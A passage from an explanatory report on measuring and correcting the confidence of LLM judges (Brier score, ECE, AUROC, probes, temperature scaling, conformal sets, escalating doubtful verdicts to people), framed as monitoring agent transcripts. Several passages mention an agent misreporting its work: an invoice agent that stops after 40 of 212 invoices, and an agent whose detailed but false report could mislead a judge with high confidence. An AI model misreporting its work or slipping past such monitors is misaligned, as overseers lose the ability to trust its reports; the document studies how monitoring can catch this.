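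The Brier score does without bins. It counts a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared differences from the judge's confidence:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the judge in the example scores 0.20. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer this measure to ECE because ECE changes with the choice of bins, and because a model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its actual confidence.

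A judge's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which transcripts to reread. Suppose a second judge is also right 74 times out of 100 but gives 74 percent confidence every time. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.19, both better than the first judge's. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts.

AUROC measures this other ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The second judge scores 0.5 and the first only 0.59. Some papers, such as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), use "calibration" for this ability to rank, so a claim that a judge is well calibrated can mean either that its confidence matches its accuracy or that it tends to be more confident when it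 is right.

### Ways of obtaining confidence

The easiest way to get a judge's confidence is to ask for it as a number along with the verdict. This works with any model, but the number is just more text the model generated.

Developers can also read a judge's confidence from token probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability before it picks one. If "A" has a probability of 0.9 and "B" 0.1 at the point where the judge names the better answer, its confidence in A is 90 percent. Many companies don't let customers see these probabilities.

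Another option is to run the judge several times and treat how often it gives the same verdict as its confidence. This takes more compute, and a judge that gives the same wrong verdict in all ten runs would still score 100 percent confidence.

The last method uses the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, to predict whether a verdict is correct. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) did this by training linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations. They chose the weights to bring the sum as close as possible to 1 when the verdict was right and 0 when it was wrong. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of verdicts that developers know to be right or wrong.

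On JudgeBench, the probes' ECE was 37 to 58 percent lower than that of stated confidence for six judges built on Llama and Qwen models. But the probes were hardly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. For Llama 70B, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.077, while AUROC went from 0.580 to 0.581. Only the smallest Llama judge gained more than two points of AUROC, and its score was still close to chance, at 0.52. A developer who used these probes could estimate much more accurately how many verdicts were wrong, but would be hardly any better at identifying which ones.

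### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to judge the 350 answer pairs in JudgeBench and state their confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74.2 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right on about half the pairs and had an ECE of 39.3 points.

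The worst of these figures are hard to interpret. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20 percent of pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent, and Tian and colleagues don't explain why. They may have counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, in which case guessing would score 25 percent. This scoring would also make the judges look more overconfident than they were, because each judge would have rated its confidence in one verdict while the researchers scored it on two.

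No method of obtaining confidence was best for every judge. Estimating confidence by counting verdicts over ten runs gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence for five judges and a higher one for nine. Counting lowered ECE from 30 points to 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but raised it from 18 to 35 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tian and colleagues also had one model read other judges' verdicts and explanations, then give its own verdict. With Qwen3-235B as that model, accuracy was 86.3 percent and ECE was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0 percent and 10.8 points for a majority vote. With GPT-4o, accuracy stayed at 49.7 percent and ECE rose to 44 points, so the method depends heavily on which model combines the verdicts.

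Newer judges do better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, the model that picks from fixed answers, with 16 other judges, including GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-6 Astra gave at least 90 percent confidence on JudgeBench, it was right 98 percent of the time. But a judge that is often confident can make many of its mistakes with high confidence, even if nearly all its confident verdicts are right. The table shows the share of each judge's errors made with at least 90 percent confidence.

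| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

If developers reread only the verdicts given with less than 90 percent confidence, they would see three-quarters of GPT-6's mistakes on JudgeBench but less than a third of Gemini's. Gemini's confidence was also a poor guide to position bias. When the researchers swapped the two answers, 52 percent of the Gemini verdicts that changed had come with at least 90 percent confidence, compared with none of GPT-6's.

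Even newer judges can be confident when they cannot check the answer. Li and colleagues asked Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether 200 general answers contained made-up content, without giving them reference material. The judges matched the human labels on 54 to 56 percent of the answers, but their average confidence was 91 to 96 percent. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, where 0.5 is chance level. A judge that saw only the invoice agent's final message, without the log, would also have almost no way to check it.

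Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the gold-standard labels. On HaluEval, which tests whether an answer is supported by the evidence provided, GPT-6 seemed to make 296 errors with at least 90 percent confidence. Li and colleagues had a person check the disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers. After those corrections, only 4 of GPT-6's 32 errors in the sample remained, as did 10 of Jev's 30. When a judge appears confidently wrong, it is probably worth checking the label before concluding that the judge is overconfident.

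### Hard questions and easy ones

A judge's calibration also depends on how hard the items are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. A model that reported 85 percent confidence on every item would show the same pattern.

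ConfidenceBench gives some idea of how models compare with a person, although it tests them on answering questions instead of judging. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that hardly anyone could answer, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, at 0.103. Guessing at random with 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

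A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost level with the best models, despite getting more answers wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7 percent of the time and would have scored 0.143 by giving 82.7 percent confidence on every question. The volunteer was right 70.5 percent of the time and would have scored 0.208 the same way. Varying their confidence from question to question improved Gemini's score by 28 percent and the volunteer's by half, which suggests that the volunteer had a better sense of which answers were wrong. This is only one person, though.

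### Corrections fitted on other tasks

If a judge is consistently overconfident, developers can correct its figures afterwards. A common method, temperature scaling, converts each confidence into log-odds, divides by a constant T, and converts back:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

With T = 2, a confidence of 95 percent becomes 81 percent and one of 70 percent becomes 60 percent. In the example of 100 verdicts, this would reduce ECE from 0.11 to 0.03. AUROC would still be 0.59, because the correction keeps the verdicts in the same order.

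Developers need labelled verdicts to choose T, but they may have them only from another task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction still works when the task changes. Their judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, summarising and programming. The table gives results for eight small judges on all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, or 448 transfers in total. Platt scaling is a similar correction that multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

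| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers where it made the score worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all the other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

A correction fitted to sixteen labels from the task being judged did better than any correction fitted to other tasks. However, these judges were so badly calibrated that almost any adjustment toward 50 percent confidence would have helped. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.414 before correction, while giving 50 percent confidence every time would score 0.25. The best correction only lowered their average to about 0.243.

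Platt scaling could help stronger judges less and harm them more. For four somewhat larger judges, scaling fitted on another task gave worse results in 55 percent of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score by 0.052 (higher is worse), while scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task lowered the average by the same amount and never made the score worse. Each task had only 40 answers, so the results for individual transfers are noisy.

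A few local labels are not always enough to correct a judge's confidence either. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for Jev on each benchmark, using 64 pairs from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. On new pairs from the same benchmarks, the corrected probabilities were slightly worse than the originals. A small set of labels can apparently improve a badly calibrated judge but make a reasonably calibrated one worse, so developers should test any correction on labels that were not used to fit it.

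Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without any labels from it. Suppose a judge gives the same confidence to every transcript in two sets that look alike, but is right on 25 percent of one set and 75 percent of the other. Without labels, a correction has to assign both sets the same confidence, so the corrected confidence will be off by at least 25 points on one of them.

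Developers who correct a judge's confidence also have to reconsider their cutoff for accepting answers. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the rule was to accept every answer that a judge scored at 50 percent or more. A correction fitted on other tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74 to 37 percent. The average loss from the decisions rose, even though the probabilities had improved.

### Conformal prediction sets

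Developers can use conformal prediction to turn a judge's score into a set of plausible human scores. They compare the judge's scores with human scores on a labelled sample and find the largest gap between the two in, for example, the closest 90 percent of cases. If that gap is one point, a score of 3 becomes the set 2, 3 and 4. In the long run, at least 90 percent of such sets will contain the human score.

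This guarantee holds only if new items come from the same source as the labelled sample, an assumption that *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) also identifies in related methods. Even then, it applies only to average coverage. If 20 of 200 transcripts are hard, the sets could contain the human score for 171 of the 180 easy ones (95 percent) and only 9 of the 20 hard ones (45 percent), and coverage would still be 90 percent.

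In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) calculated such sets for four older judges that scored SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. The table shows the average number of scores per set.

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
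| Mistral Small | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The criterion mattered more than the judge. For fluency, the sets included almost every possible score, so they gave no useful information about a summary. Gupta and Kumar suggest that this is partly because the summaries were all fluent, so the judges had little to distinguish.

They also conclude that the width of a set reflects how hard a document is to judge. Different judges tended to have wide sets for the same documents, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three criteria but 0.10 on coherence. Across all judges and criteria, width correlated with the judge's error at 0.576.

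Matching set widths between judges are weaker evidence of a summary's difficulty than they seem, because each judge has one allowance per criterion, which applies to every summary. With an allowance of one point, a score of 3 gives a set of 2, 3 and 4, while a score of 5 gives only 4 and 5 because the scale ends there. For a given judge and criterion, the width therefore depends only on the score, and two judges can have matching widths just because they give similar scores. Most of the correlation between width and error also comes from comparing different criteria. Within a single criterion, it was 0.34 for consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance. The sets seem useful for deciding which criteria to trust, but not for finding the difficult summaries.

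### Sending doubtful cases to people

In the example of 100 verdicts, developers could send the 40 less confident ones to human reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would correct 14 of the judge's 26 errors. Reviewing 40 transcripts chosen at random would correct about ten, so using the judge's confidence to choose them adds about four corrections. The judge reported 95 percent confidence in the other 12 errors, so a cutoff would catch them only if it sent all 100 verdicts to reviewers.

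Reading a random sample of a judge's confident verdicts would at least reveal confident mistakes, just as sampling the transcripts on which two judges agree would reveal shared ones. This check is especially important when the behaviour is rare, because a judge that misses a subtle deception may be quite sure that the transcript is harmless.

Choosing a confidence cutoff by intuition is also risky. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) set a target that a judge's accepted verdicts should match the majority of human raters at least 90 percent of the time. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts when its confidence was at least 90 percent met this target in only 42 percent of 1,000 random trials on summaries.

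Their own method starts with a very strict cutoff and relaxes it step by step, as long as a labelled sample shows with 90 percent certainty that the accepted verdicts agree with people often enough. With 500 labelled items, and weaker models handling the easier cases, this met the target in 90.8 percent of trials. But the judges could decide only 55.7 percent of the summaries, so people would have had to judge the rest. The models are now old, and a better judge would leave less work for people.

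Li and colleagues sent Jev's doubtful verdicts to GPT-6 instead of to people, and the share they sent varied widely. With a cutoff of 90 percent, 25 percent of RewardBench pairs and 65 percent of JudgeBench pairs went to GPT-6. In a later test on two new sets of pairs, the researchers chose the cutoffs using 100 labels per set. Jev and GPT-6 together matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved a quarter of its fee, but 74 percent of the pairs still had to go to GPT-6. At that rate, a developer using people instead of GPT-6 would have 7,400 of every 10,000 transcripts to read.

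Confident errors were also more common when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers, Jev's error rate at 90 percent confidence or higher was 1.5 percent when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9 percent when the worse answer was. An agent that writes a detailed but false report could mislead a judge in the same way, and a person might never read its transcript.

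### Being right and being agreed with

Jung and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the probability that most people would agree with the verdict, not the probability that it is correct. To estimate it, they asked the judge for a verdict five times, each time showing it examples of a different person's past choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on a set of chatbot answers, this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 to 0.095.

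On a factual question, a judge's confidence that its answer is correct can differ greatly from its forecast of how many people would agree. A judge that has found the line in the log where the invoice agent stops after 40 invoices should be almost certain that the agent did not check all 212. If half of all readers would miss that line, the judge's forecast of agreement should be much lower.

When a rubric allows more than one reasonable answer, a judge's confidence may only make sense as a forecast of the share of people who would choose its label. Checking that forecast against majority labels can make an accurate judge look badly underconfident. Suppose 60 percent of readers would call each of 100 transcripts deceptive, and a judge labels each one "deceptive" with 60 percent confidence. Its forecast is exactly right, but its label matches the majority every time, so its expected calibration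 error (ECE) is 0.40, the gap between 100 percent accuracy and 60 percent confidence. Developers would instead need to compare its confidence with the share of people who chose the label.

Researchers could also ask human raters how sure they are. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and a model judge compared stories and rated their confidence. When both gave the highest confidence rating, they agreed 97 percent of the time. When only the judge was that confident, they agreed less often. The judge gave the highest confidence rating for most of the stories, so its confidence was little help in identifying the difficult ones.

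### Weights and probabilities in indexing

None of the indexing studies covered so far reports how sure indexers were of the terms they chose, so there is no figure from indexing to compare with these. Most indexing systems wouldn't have recorded it anyway. *Seeing the Wood for the Trees* points out that in subject indexing a term is normally either on the record or not, and argues for giving each term a weight.

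In a weighted index, the trial of glasses might have "accidental falls" at 0.9, "eyeglasses" at 0.8 and a heading for costs at 0.2. These weights describe how much of the paper is about each topic, not how confident the indexer is. An indexer can be certain that costs are a minor topic. Weighting also adds work to an already demanding job, as Lu and Mao (2015) acknowledge in *An automatic approach to weighted subject indexing*. They proposed a program that calculates weights for MeSH headings from the text of each document, after an indexer has chosen the headings.

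The National Library of Medicine used a rough quality estimate for automatic indexing when it chose the journals for First Line by how well its program already did on them. Like the confidence of the judge that always gives 74 percent, an estimate for a whole journal can be accurate on average without showing which records are wrong.

*On Relevance, Probabilistic Indexing and Information Retrieval* (Maron and Kuhns, 1960) proposed probabilistic indexing, the closest precedent for a judge's confidence. Given a request, a computer calculates a "relevance number" for each document, which measures the probability that the document will satisfy the requester, and then ranks the documents by that number. *An Historical Note on the Origins of Probabilistic Indexing* (Maron, 2008) explains that the aim was to replace two-valued thinking about retrieval with probabilities.

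The relevance number is a forecast of whether a document will satisfy the person who asked for it, so a library could check its calibration by asking searchers, but not by consulting a second indexer's list of terms. If the numbers are well calibrated, about 70 percent of the documents with a number of 0.7 should satisfy the people who asked for them.
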